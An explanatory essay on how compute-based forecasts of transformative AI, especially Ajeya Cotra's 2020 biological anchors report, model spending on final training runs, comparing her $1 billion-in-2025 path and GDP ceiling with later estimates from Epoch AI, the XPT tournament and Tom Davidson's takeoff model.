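# Assumed and actual spending on AI training runs in compute-based timeline forecasts

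## How a compute-based forecast turns money into a date

A compute-based timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach some high level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to build such a system and how much a developer could buy in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could buy enough. Because developers have to pay for computation, every such forecast includes an assumption about how much someone will spend on building one system.

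The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a long draft by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. Cotra tried to estimate the arrival date of transformative AI (TAI), which means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said TAI would make the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of about 25. Open Philanthropy mostly wanted to know whether TAI within 10 to 20 years was a serious possibility, because the answer would change how much money it put into AI risk and how specific its bets could be. Cotra wrote most of the draft before July 2020 and posted it that September. In her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned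 that the estimates were "very much in flux".

As Cotra told Filan, Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others had already argued in the 1990s that human-level AI would come once a computer as powerful as the brain cost something like $1,000 or $10,000, which tended to put the date between 2010 and 2030. She objected that they had counted the cost of running a brain-sized program but not the cost of finding it. More important for the question of spending, they assumed a fixed budget and falling hardware prices, while Cotra also let the budget grow, from $1 billion for one run in 2025 to hundreds of billions of dollars by the middle of the century.

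### Training runs and the FLOP

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in place of the explicit rules of older software. Developers find good values for the parameters by training the network. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a network that must tell dogs from cats. The network starts in a random state, and a developer feeds it a million correctly labeled photographs. After each wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network is more likely to label a similar photograph correctly. A training run is this whole process, from the random start to the finished model. The final training run produces the model the developer keeps, and its cost excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and researchers' salaries.

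A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition in the number format that AI chips use. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. When Cotra wrote, the most expensive run in any published paper was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft. That run used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

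FLOP are convenient for forecasters because a FLOP count means roughly the same thing on a chip from 2015 as on one from 2025, outsiders can often estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, and computation has a market price. Algorithms and data have no such common unit. The claim that computation is what holds AI back needs a separate argument, and Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, collected the main points in a 2022 summary of the report. Many deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more computation. Performance also improves in a regular way as developers scale up training, a pattern known as scaling laws. And the computation used in the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012.

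The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 44-fold figure comes from one image-recognition task while the 10 billion describes the biggest runs anyone chose to pay for. Karnofsky points out a more basic weakness, which is that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter. For tasks such as scientific research, that last requirement may be prohibitively hard to meet. A forecaster who treats computation as the bottleneck assumes that developers can get these other things once they have the computation.

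### What a transformative model would need

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra began with how much computation went into the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. She started from a colleague's estimate of the brain's speed. The brain has something like 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP, which gives a central figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She added one OOM, reasoning that engineers' designs usually perform worse than evolved ones, and took 10¹⁶ FLOP per second as the speed of a transformative model that works at human pace.

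How much computation it takes to *train* such a model is much less clear, so she used six "biological anchors", each weighted by how likely it is to match the true requirement. The lifetime anchor (5%) counts what one brain computes from infancy to adulthood, and the evolution anchor (10%) counts what all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors extend the trends of existing networks to one of brain size, assuming that the model acts for a short (20%), medium (30%) or long (15%) time before it gets useful feedback. The genome anchor (10%) is similar but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The last 10% covers the case that all six are too low, in which Cotra assumed that TAI would not come this century.

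The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, so their formula is worth a look:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's FLOP per second at human pace. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of activity that make up one data point. The term in brackets is the number of data points, which depends on the number of parameters P. K and α come from measurements on existing models, and α is about 0.8. With Cotra's central values, the product is around 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. A model that learns by predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. A model that must work on a research project for months before anyone can judge the result has a horizon of millions of seconds, so its training takes millions of times more compute. Cotra let H run from one second to about 32 years and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She told Filan that the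 whole distribution of compute requirements spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The estimate of required compute also depends on a guess about what companies would have paid for a gamble, which is the same kind of guess as the spending path. Cotra reasoned that if a run the size of AlphaStar's were enough for TAI, some company would have done it already, or would at least have trained models with massive economic effects. She therefore cut the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero and discounted the values from there up to 10²⁷, more lightly the higher they were. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She told Filan that she found a price of $1 million very hard to believe, while at $30 billion she was indifferent as to whether anyone would have tried. People who expected TAI within about five years objected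 that she was trusting markets too much and ruling out their view in advance. She half agreed ("I sort of am, but not in an absolute sense").

The 2020 requirement then falls over time, because researchers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. OpenAI had found that the computation needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because researchers had worked directly on reducing the computation for that task and nobody had yet done so for a transformative one. She was less sure of this estimate than of her forecasts for hardware prices and spending.

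### Two equations and a date

Everything now comes down to a comparison of two quantities for each year:

affordable FLOP = dollars for the final run × FLOP per dollar

required FLOP = 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020

Cotra calls the dollars "willingness to spend", the most that any single actor would pay for the computation of one final run. She told Filan that the term was somewhat ambiguous. She meant the amount people would pay if they believed they had a good chance of getting something close to TAI but weren't sure of it. FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, depends on the chips, and she expected it to double about every two and a half years until it neared a physical or economic limit.

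For example, in Cotra's spending path a run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the amount doubles about every two years, reaching roughly $180 billion by 2040. Her spreadsheet starts 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and six doublings bring that to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ by 2040. Multiplying the two gives close to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the requirement halves every two and a half years from 2020, the algorithmic gain by 2040 is a factor of 2⁸, or 256, so $180 billion would buy the equivalent of about 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Forecasters call this adjusted quantity effective compute, meaning FLOP multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. Epoch AI gives median requirements of about 10³² FLOP for the short-horizon anchor, 10³³ for the genome anchor and 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium-horizon anchor. In 2040, the short-horizon run is therefore probably affordable, the genome-sized run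 has about even odds of being affordable, and the medium-horizon run is probably still too expensive. This estimate of effective compute is slightly high, because in the full model each trend slows as it nears its limit.

The probability that the required compute is affordable in a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below effective compute in that year. A tenfold increase in spending, price-performance or algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute tenfold, so each has the same effect on that probability.

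Cotra's model represents the compute requirement as a probability distribution covering 22 OOMs, but it represents spending and hardware prices as single lines, with one figure for each year. All the spread in its output therefore comes from doubt about the requirement. Any doubt Cotra may have had about whether a developer would pay $10 billion or $100 billion in 2031 doesn't affect the final curve. A reader who distrusts the spending path has to enter another one and rerun the spreadsheet. Cotra told Filan that a higher starting sum mostly affects the probability for the next five years, while a higher ceiling mostly affects the middle and later part of the curve. Using a single spending path is easier to defend for the median than for the next ten years. A couple of OOMs of doubt about money are small beside 22, but only the low end of the requirement matters in the next ten years, which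 was the period that interested Open Philanthropy.

The model gave a probability of about 8% that someone could afford to train a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra then rounded the median to 2050 for the arrival of TAI. She also ran the model with inputs that favored earlier or later dates, and concluded that 2040 was the earliest median she considered plausible and 2080 the latest. The probability of TAI by 2036 was 45% with the early inputs, 18% with her best guess and 2% with the late inputs, according to figures collected in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

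### Which event the date refers to

The year 2052 is when the computation becomes affordable, which Cotra used as a proxy for when TAI arrives. She noted that TAI could come later if data or training environments were missing, if the trained model proved too unreliable to use, or if regulation or a catastrophe stalled research. It could come sooner if many specialised systems together had the effect she expected of one general model, or if a model far better than people at some tasks and worse at others were enough. She guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out around 2050. She thought the forecast's probabilities were too high for the next few years, which leave little time to find a cheaper route, and too low for the end of the century.

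Filan pointed out that a developer who can pay for a training run may still need a long time to finish it. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP takes about 100,000 days. Cotra answered that developers can often split the work, processing 100,000 data points in parallel with only about 1,000 steps that have to happen in sequence. She expected this to hold for the anchors that require low or moderate amounts of compute and was unsure about those that require the most.

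Later forecasters still compared required and available computation but changed the event they were forecasting, so their medians need some adjustment before they can be compared with Cotra's. Karnofsky, who took his timelines largely from Cotra's model, focused on AI that could automate all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Tom Davidson, who extended her framework at Open Philanthropy in 2023, tracked the share of the economy's cognitive tasks that AI can do until it reached all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), his changes moved the median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever a human mind can, from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models an even earlier event, the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather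 lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

An automated coder could exist some years before the economy doubles every two and a half years, so an early date for the coder and a late date for TAI can both be right. Comparisons of Cotra's own forecasts over time also need this caution. A commenter in the forum thread *My timelines are now roughly similar on the object level* compared her newer near-term probabilities with those from 2020 and found the newer ones about five times higher. The commenter did not take this increase at face value, because the 2020 probabilities are for TAI becoming affordable and the newer ones are for a substantially weaker milestone than TAI.

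## The 2020 report's spending path: starting level, growth and ceiling

Cotra's spending path starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles about every two years and levels off at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She gave her reasons in Part 4 of the 2020 report, *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*. She based the starting level on how fast training runs had grown in the 2010s, the growth rate on how much money the big technology companies had, and the ceiling on what the US government spent on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings.

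All her figures are in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so her $1 billion is about $1.2 billion in 2025 dollars. This correction is small next to the other uncertainties, but it is needed to compare her spending path with prices reported in the news.

### The final run and the rest of the project

Cotra's model includes only the cost of the final training run, as she told Filan on AXRP (2021), his podcast about AI risk research. Evidence about what a company or government can afford is nearly always about whole projects, so she needed a ratio to convert a project's budget into spending on its final run.

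She estimated that in 2020 the ratio of a project's total cost to the cost of its final training run was between 10 and 100. A $1 million final run, like AlphaStar's, would therefore imply a total project cost of $10 million to $100 million. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, because developers would have a much stronger incentive to reduce it as runs grew. A lab can afford to spend 50 times the cost of a $1 million final run on the work leading up to it, but for a $1 billion run the same multiple would come to $50 billion.

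Both ranges are Cotra's judgement, and the fall from one to the other is a forecast. That fall makes her spending path more plausible than it first looks. Suppose the largest run in 2020 cost $4 million and the ratio was 30, so the project cost $120 million. If the ratio has dropped to 4.5 by the time a run costs $1 billion, that project costs $4.5 billion. The final run has become 250 times more expensive, but the project budget has grown less than 40-fold. If the ratio had stayed at 30, the project would have cost $30 billion.

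### A billion dollars by 2025

Cotra started from the $1 million cost of training AlphaStar. She supposed that some company had done a slightly more expensive run without publishing it, and guessed that it cost $2 million to $8 million. Outsiders could not check this. She then assumed that spending would rise to $1 billion in 2025, citing a trend that OpenAI had reported in 2018.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimates the computation behind well-known AI results from 2012 onwards. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the length of the run, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. The two methods differed by less than 10%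 for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. The researchers aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

They found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Chips had improved, but they attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most of the results in the data from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics chips, while by 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100.

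Extending this line to 2025 gives a much higher cost than Cotra's $1 billion. If the largest run of 2020 used 10²³ FLOP and the total grew tenfold each year, the largest run of 2025 would use 10²⁸ FLOP, which would cost $25 billion at the spreadsheet's 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Her $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 4,000 times as much as AlphaStar used. Higher spending accounts for a factor of 1,000 and cheaper chips for a factor of four.

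Going from $8 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025 requires spending to grow by a factor of 2.6 a year, or 3.5 if it starts at $2 million. In the OpenAI trend, after subtracting the gain from cheaper chips, spending grows by a factor of about 7.6 a year. The trend is therefore good evidence that spending was rising quickly, but the $1 billion figure is Cotra's judgement about how much the growth would slow.

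Cotra was right not to extend the trend unchanged. A run that cost $1 million in 2020 and grew 7.6 times a year would cost about $190 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Within weeks of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had argued that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to limit the trend eventually, and wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long it would last. But the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, which left plenty of room for growth, and OpenAI's researchers thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. In its 2022 summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI said it had found OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate too high and saw evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

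A better comparison for Cotra's first five years came in 2023, when Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated the final-run cost of 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. The cost grew about 3.2 times per year (half an OOM), within the range of 2.6 to 3.5 that Cotra's path needs. The comparison is rough because individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of several and the sample includes many systems besides the record holders. Still, it suggests her growth rate up to 2025 was close to the normal pace of the previous decade.

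Cotra also had interim figures of $20 million for the end of 2020 and $80 million for the end of 2021. On this path, spending rises fourfold in one year, then roughly doubles each year to reach $1 billion in the middle of 2025. Growth was therefore already slowing before 2025, and anyone checking the path in 2021 or 2022 would have been checking its steepest part.

Her conservative estimate for 2025 was $300 million. To get there from $2 million to $8 million, spending has to grow by 2.1 to 2.7 times a year. If it then doubles every two years, it reaches $1 billion in the middle of 2028, so the lower start is the same as a delay of three and a half years in the spending path. (The delay in the forecast date is shorter, because chips and algorithms go on improving in the meantime.)

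### From company balance sheets to a two-year doubling

For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated how much a company could afford to spend on a single training run. The large AI companies each had around $100 billion in cash and, given their market value, could perhaps borrow several hundred billion more. If AI still looked promising in the 2030s, they would probably be worth more. She concluded that a company could plausibly spend low hundreds of billions of dollars on one run by 2040.

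The growth rate follows from the two end points:

doubling time = 15 years ÷ log₂(cost of the 2040 run ÷ cost of the 2025 run)

If the 2040 run costs $200 billion, spending has to double 7.6 times between 2025 and 2040, or once every 1.96 years. The doubling time is 2.3 years if the 2040 run costs $100 billion and 1.8 years if it costs $300 billion, so two years is a reasonable approximation for the whole range. Cotra derived this doubling time from a guess about 2025 and a guess about 2040, and nobody had observed it in actual spending on training runs.

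A reader who finds that the 2025 figure was too high or too low can correct the path in two ways. One is to keep the two-year doubling and shift the whole path, so that a $300 million run in 2025 leads to one of about $54 billion in 2040. The other is to keep Cotra's argument about balance sheets, which implies that a company could afford a $200 billion run in 2040 whatever it spent in 2025. Spending would then have to double every 1.6 years from $300 million, and the forecast's error would shrink over time. The second option is closer to her reasoning, but the spreadsheet works the first way, because the user enters a starting level and a doubling time separately.

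The cash holdings and market values are facts, but the assumption that a company would put such sums into one project is a judgement, and a bold one if the project costs several times as much as the final run. At the low end of Cotra's range for the ratio of project cost to final-run cost, a final run of $181 billion belongs to a project of about $360 billion, which a rich company with good credit might manage. At a ratio of five, which she used for the ceiling, the project costs about $900 billion. A company with $100 billion in cash and a few hundred billion in loans could not fund that, so companies would have to become much larger by 2040. Cotra did expect them to grow in worlds where AI kept paying off, and her path depends on that expectation more than the phrase "cash on hand" suggests.

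### Why the growth slows in 2025

Together, the two arguments imply that spending grows by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 a year until 2025 and 1.41 a year after that. It therefore grows by 2.1 to 2.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from 2020 to 2025, and by 2.3 OOMs over the next fifteen years.

Epoch AI explained that Cotra started her long-run forecast in 2025 because she expected spending to grow rapidly until then and more slowly afterwards. There is strong reason to expect a slowdown at some point, since a $1 million run is a negligible expense for a large company, a $1 billion run needs board approval, and a $100 billion run puts the company's survival at risk. But the data don't support placing the slowdown in 2025 rather than 2023 or 2029.

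The choice of 2025 as the year when growth slows matters a lot. If spending kept tripling each year after that, it would reach about $240 billion in 2030, close to 1% of US GDP, compared with $5.7 billion on Cotra's path. That difference of 1.6 OOMs, within a decade of her writing, is much larger than the gap between her central and conservative starting levels. Her evidence about what companies could afford concerns the most they could pay, so it doesn't rule out the faster path, at least for the first few years. A company with $100 billion in cash could pay $10 billion or $20 billion well before 2030. To get the slow path, she had to assume that companies would move towards their limits gradually, over 15 years.

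In the slower phase of Cotra's path, after 2025, spending doubles every two years and FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half, so computation doubles about every 13 months. That is nearly twice as fast as between 1959 and 2012, when OpenAI's data show the computation in notable AI runs doubling about every two years. Chips improved at roughly that rate over the same period, so spending can't have grown much.

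### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

No company or country can double its spending forever, so Cotra needed a maximum. She took it from two American megaprojects, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon. From these she estimated that a government could spend around 0.75% of GDP each year for about four years. She thought that transformative AI would be worth more than either, both economically and strategically, and raised the figure to 1% of GDP for five years. She then assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as the final run:

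ceiling = (1% of GDP × 5 years) ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP

Cotra's ceiling on the final training run is 1% of a year's GDP. This matches the project's assumed annual spending only because the project lasts five years and costs five times as much as the final run. The whole project costs 5% of a year's GDP. US GDP in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so the ceiling would have been about $210 billion and the project would have cost a little over $1 trillion. Cotra assumed that the largest economy would grow by 3% a year, which raises the ceiling to about $380 billion in 2040.

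Only the 0.75% and the four years in this calculation come from history. With the same ratio of five, they would give a ceiling of 0.6% of GDP. The increase to 1% is Cotra's allowance for the greater value of TAI. The ratio matters more, and she expected it to fall to between 2 and 10. The ceiling would be 2.5% of GDP at a ratio of 2 and 0.5% at a ratio of 10.

The choice of ceiling makes no difference for dates before 2040. Spending that starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years reaches a ceiling of 0.5% of GDP in about 2040 and a ceiling of 2.5% in about 2045. A reader who rejects the comparison with Apollo can therefore ignore it when using the model to decide whether TAI is likely by 2036.

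The report's argument for spending growth is about companies, but its ceiling is about a government. Willingness to spend covers any single actor, so Cotra could use whichever was larger. Some readers thought that a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became far more concentrated, and doubted that governments would get involved in this way. Others noted that 1% of US GDP was then about $230 billion, less than one year's revenue at Google, so a company that persuaded its investors might spend that much without a government.

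### The path year by year

The table compares spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years with a ceiling of 1% of US GDP, assuming GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 and growth of 3% a year. All amounts are in 2020 dollars.

| Year | Largest final run | Ceiling (1% of GDP) | Run as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $240 billion | 0.004% |
| 2027 | $2 billion | $260 billion | 0.008% |
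| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $280 billion | 0.02% |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $330 billion | 0.1% |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $380 billion | 0.5% |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $440 billion | 1% |

Spending reaches the ceiling in 2042, at just over $400 billion. From then on it grows only as fast as GDP, and a run in 2050 costs about $510 billion. In the full model, spending growth slows before the ceiling is reached, so the values around 2040 are somewhat lower than those in the table.

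Most of the spending growth before her median of 2052 has therefore happened by 2042. Spending adds only about 0.1 OOM over the next ten years, so nearly all further gains in effective compute have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

Sources disagree about the growth rate, but only a doubling every two years fits Cotra's reasoning. The argument about company balance sheets leads to that rate, and both Epoch AI's summary of the report and a surviving copy of the spreadsheet give it. Later comparisons between her inputs and those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, attribute a doubling time of 2.5 years to her. With a doubling every 2.5 years, a $1 billion run in 2025 becomes one of $64 billion in 2040, which doesn't fit her estimate of low hundreds of billions.

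The 2.5-year figure may be an average, since spending that doubles every two years, reaches the ceiling in 2042 and then follows GDP has an average doubling time of 2.5 years between 2025 and 2047. It may also be a mistake, because 2.5 years is Cotra's doubling time for FLOP per dollar, which is in a neighbouring row of the same spreadsheet. Both explanations are guesses. The difference is worth clearing up because, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the doubling time of spending could significantly change expected timelines for people who accept something like Cotra's compute requirements.

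### What critics said about the path

Most early critics did not dispute the spending path. The best example is Hobbhahn (2022), *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which rebuilt the model with different inputs and moved the median from 2052 to 2036 without disputing how much developers would pay. Marius Hobbhahn thought that Cotra had set the brain-based requirement too high, underestimated algorithmic progress, given too much weight to the evolution and genome anchors, and ruled out small requirements too quickly. He also thought she had been too optimistic about hardware. This was his only change toward later dates, and he withdrew it in 2023.

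Hobbhahn tried to change as few inputs as possible, so he may not have agreed with the figure of $1 billion in 2025 even though he left it unchanged. His revision still shortened the forecast by 16 years without changing the spending assumptions. He also called the model overconfident because it gave hardware and algorithmic progress single values. That criticism applies to spending too, perhaps more strongly, because chip prices have a long historical record and the two-year doubling in spending has none.

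A reviewer who commented under Ajeya Cotra's covering note had similar priorities. The reviewer called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines but thought its distribution of compute requirements should be substantially lower, and did not mention spending. The critics' lack of interest in spending looks reasonable in hindsight, at least according to Astral Codex Ten, whose 2026 retrospective judged Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend.

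The most serious objection to the spending path is that Cotra's figures assume an actor who already sees a good chance of TAI. Some readers argued that such a clear incentive gives an upper bound on spending, and that a median forecast should allow for companies that never become convinced, or whose investors don't. They said that forecasts based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo also belong near the top of the range, because governments have very rarely spent that much on a technology.

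The spending assumed for the later years is reasonable to defend, because the model only needs an estimate of what a developer would pay once that money would be enough to train a transformative model. By then, weaker systems would presumably already be earning a lot of money, so the incentive would be much easier to see than it was in 2020. A company that wouldn't spend $181 billion on the AI of 2020 might do so after watching the technology improve for 20 years.

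The defence doesn't work for 2025, however. Cotra's $1 billion came from a trend in what researchers were already paying for systems that nobody thought were close to TAI, so it is a prediction about ordinary commercial spending, and actual spending can show it to be wrong. Her figures for the 2030s assume that companies believe TAI is within reach, which they may not. If the largest run of 2035 costs $10 billion and not $32 billion, she could still say that a company with that belief would have paid more, and it would be hard to show that she was wrong.

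Some readers thought the path too low because a determined government could push chip prices down. In 2023 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, charged about $33,000 for its H100, although the silicon inside was similar in size to that in a gaming card. If a government could get such chips for $1,500 each, its budget would buy 22 times as many, equal to about nine years of spending growth at Cotra's rate. The $1,500 is surely too low, as it leaves out most of the special memory and packaging that an AI chip needs, but the argument still holds for a smaller discount. Cotra's model converts dollars to computation at market prices, and a buyer with 1% of GDP to spend would not have to accept those prices.

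## How later forecasts set the spending path

Forecasters after Cotra set the spending path in different ways. The organisers of a forecasting tournament asked a panel to predict spending. Tom Davidson made it depend on how seriously investors take AI. Epoch AI first extended the recent trend and later calculated how much would be worth spending. The AI Futures Project took into account what AI companies earn.

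### Asking a panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 30 superforecasters answered it.

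The XPT forecasters' median for the largest training run was $35 million for 2024, about $100 million for 2030 and about $300 million for 2050. To compare these answers with Cotra's inputs, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* calculates a doubling time of 8.4 years from the 2024 and 2050 medians. Cotra's path reaches about $510 billion by 2050, about 1,700 times the forecasters' median.

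The superforecasters expected moderate growth in the 2020s and very little afterwards. Their forecasts rise from $35 million to $100 million in six years, doubling every four years, and then to $300 million over the next twenty, doubling every 12 or 13 years. The 8.4-year doubling time, which no forecaster chose, leaves out this slowdown. If a reader enters $35 million and 8.4 years in Cotra's spreadsheet, the largest run of 2030 costs $57 million, little more than half of what the panel predicted for that year.

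The analysts compare the panel's doubling time of 8.4 years with the 2.5 years they attribute to Cotra. When she reviewed their comparison, she agreed that 2.5 years was a sensible figure for the whole period from 2025 onwards, so it is more likely an average than a mistake. The fair comparison is with her path over the same period as the panel's, which rises from $1 billion in 2025 to $510 billion in 2050. That is nine doublings in 25 years, or one every 2.8 years, so the panel expected spending to double about a third as often as Cotra did.

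Part of the gap comes from method, as many of the forecasters multiplied the cost of current runs by a modest factor. The people in the tournament who gave high figures reasoned more like Cotra, starting from company budgets or past megaprojects and assuming that spending would rise quickly towards those levels.

The teams also recorded their reasons, and some of the arguments for low spending were good in 2022. Training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, and the big technology companies were cutting costs. Cotra wrote in August 2022 that the market downturn made a $1 billion run by 2025 a little less likely than she had thought. Other arguments were weaker. Some forecasters said that nobody should run an experiment for more than a few months, which would limit its cost. But developers could still train on more chips, which is where most of the growth since 2012 had come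 from. Others expected a shortage of data to lead developers to train smaller language models. Still others expected systems to become modular, so that single experiments would stay small while total spending rose. That would increase the ratio of a project's cost to the cost of its final run, which Cotra had expected to fall.

The forecasters may also have overlooked that the question covered unreleased models, which they did not mention. If they considered only published models, applying Cotra's multiple of two to eight for unreleased ones would raise their median to between $70 million and $280 million. The top of that range is close to her conservative figure of $300 million.

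Their doubts about AI itself probably matter more. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Someone who believes this has no reason to expect a $100 billion training run. Cotra's path describes what a developer would pay if it thought there was a good chance of TAI, while the tournament asked what developers would in fact pay. Using the tournament's forecasts in a model built for Cotra's question therefore brings in the forecasters' doubts about TAI. A forecaster who came to accept Cotra's requirements would probably raise the spending forecast as well.

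The answers covered a narrow range for a question reaching to 2050. For 2030, the superforecasters' 95th-percentile figure was about $250 million, a quarter of what Cotra expected for 2025. The experts' forecasts were closer to hers by about an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's cost estimates had passed the $35 million forecast by 2023, more than a year before the date it was for.

In 2023 a researcher who had worked on the institute's comparison weighed Cotra's forecast against the tournament's, in a personal capacity, and settled on a cost of $650 million for the largest training run in 2025, doubling every three years. The $650 million is halfway between Cotra's central and conservative estimates, a choice the researcher called somewhat arbitrary. The researcher thought Cotra's assumptions about incentives and megaprojects gave upper bounds, and so lengthened her doubling time from 2.5 years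 to three. The tournament contributed almost nothing to the result, because its near-term figures already looked so wrong that the researcher gave its growth rate no weight. On the researcher's path the largest run costs about $2 billion in 2030 and $21 billion in 2040, against $181 billion in 2040 on Cotra's.

### Spending that jumps when investors wake up

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn doing them, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is that the second system needs about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first. How long that increase takes depends on how fast spending grows once AI is already very useful, and Davidson did not think spending growth in quieter years was a good guide to that.

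His *Takeoff speeds report* therefore has a "wake-up", the point at which governments and the leaders of large technology companies realise that AI could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. After it, they invest as fast as they can. He splits the cost of the largest run into two factors:

dollars for the largest run = dollars spent on computation worldwide × share of it that goes to the largest run

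The growth rates of the factors then add up:

g(largest run) = g(worldwide spending) + g(share)

Davidson assumes that after the wake-up, worldwide spending grows at a continuous rate of 22% a year and the largest run's share of it grows at 75%, so the cost of the largest run grows at 97%. At that rate, the cost is e^0.97, or 2.6, times as large after a year and doubles in under nine months. Once the share can't rise any further, the cost grows at only 22% and doubles about every three years.

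The 22% is an estimate of how fast the world can make more chips. Davidson thought that after the wake-up buyers would pay almost anything, so chip production would limit growth. He looked at the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, which had grown at 14% to 29% a year, and at munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew at 20% to 45%. He also considered how long a chip factory takes to build. If the number of factories can double in the two to five years it takes to build one, output grows at 14% to 35% a year. He averaged the midpoints of the ranges he drew from these comparisons, and described all such estimates in the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

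The estimate of how fast the largest run's share of AI chips would grow has less support. Davidson calculated that this share grew at a rate of about 150% between 2012 and 2018, or tenfold every 18 months. He expected growth to slow because it is hard to make one run work across a large part of the world's chips, and he guessed a tenfold rise every two years, which corresponds to a rate of 110%. His report uses 110% where it explains the guess but 75% where it calculates total spending growth. With the higher figure, spending after the wake-up would grow 3.7-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold.

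The smaller the share is at the start, the longer the fast growth lasts. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, estimated for Davidson that the world's stand-alone graphics chips could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if they ran without a break for a year. Including every phone and laptop processor made the total ten times higher. Davidson assumed that one run could use at most 10% of the total, for example by using 30% of the world's chips for four months. The largest known run in 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three to four OOMs below that limit.

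He expected developers to use up much of that room before the wake-up. PaLM had cost about $10 million, and his median guess for the largest run of 2030 was $4 billion, a 400-fold increase. He expected the world's total computation to grow only about fivefold over the same period, so about two OOMs of the room would be used up. After 2030 the model holds the share constant until the wake-up. Spending therefore grows fast until 2030, slowly until the wake-up, very fast until the share reaches its limit, and then slowly again. Before 2030 the cost of the largest run more than doubles each year, which isn't far below the rate after the wake-up.

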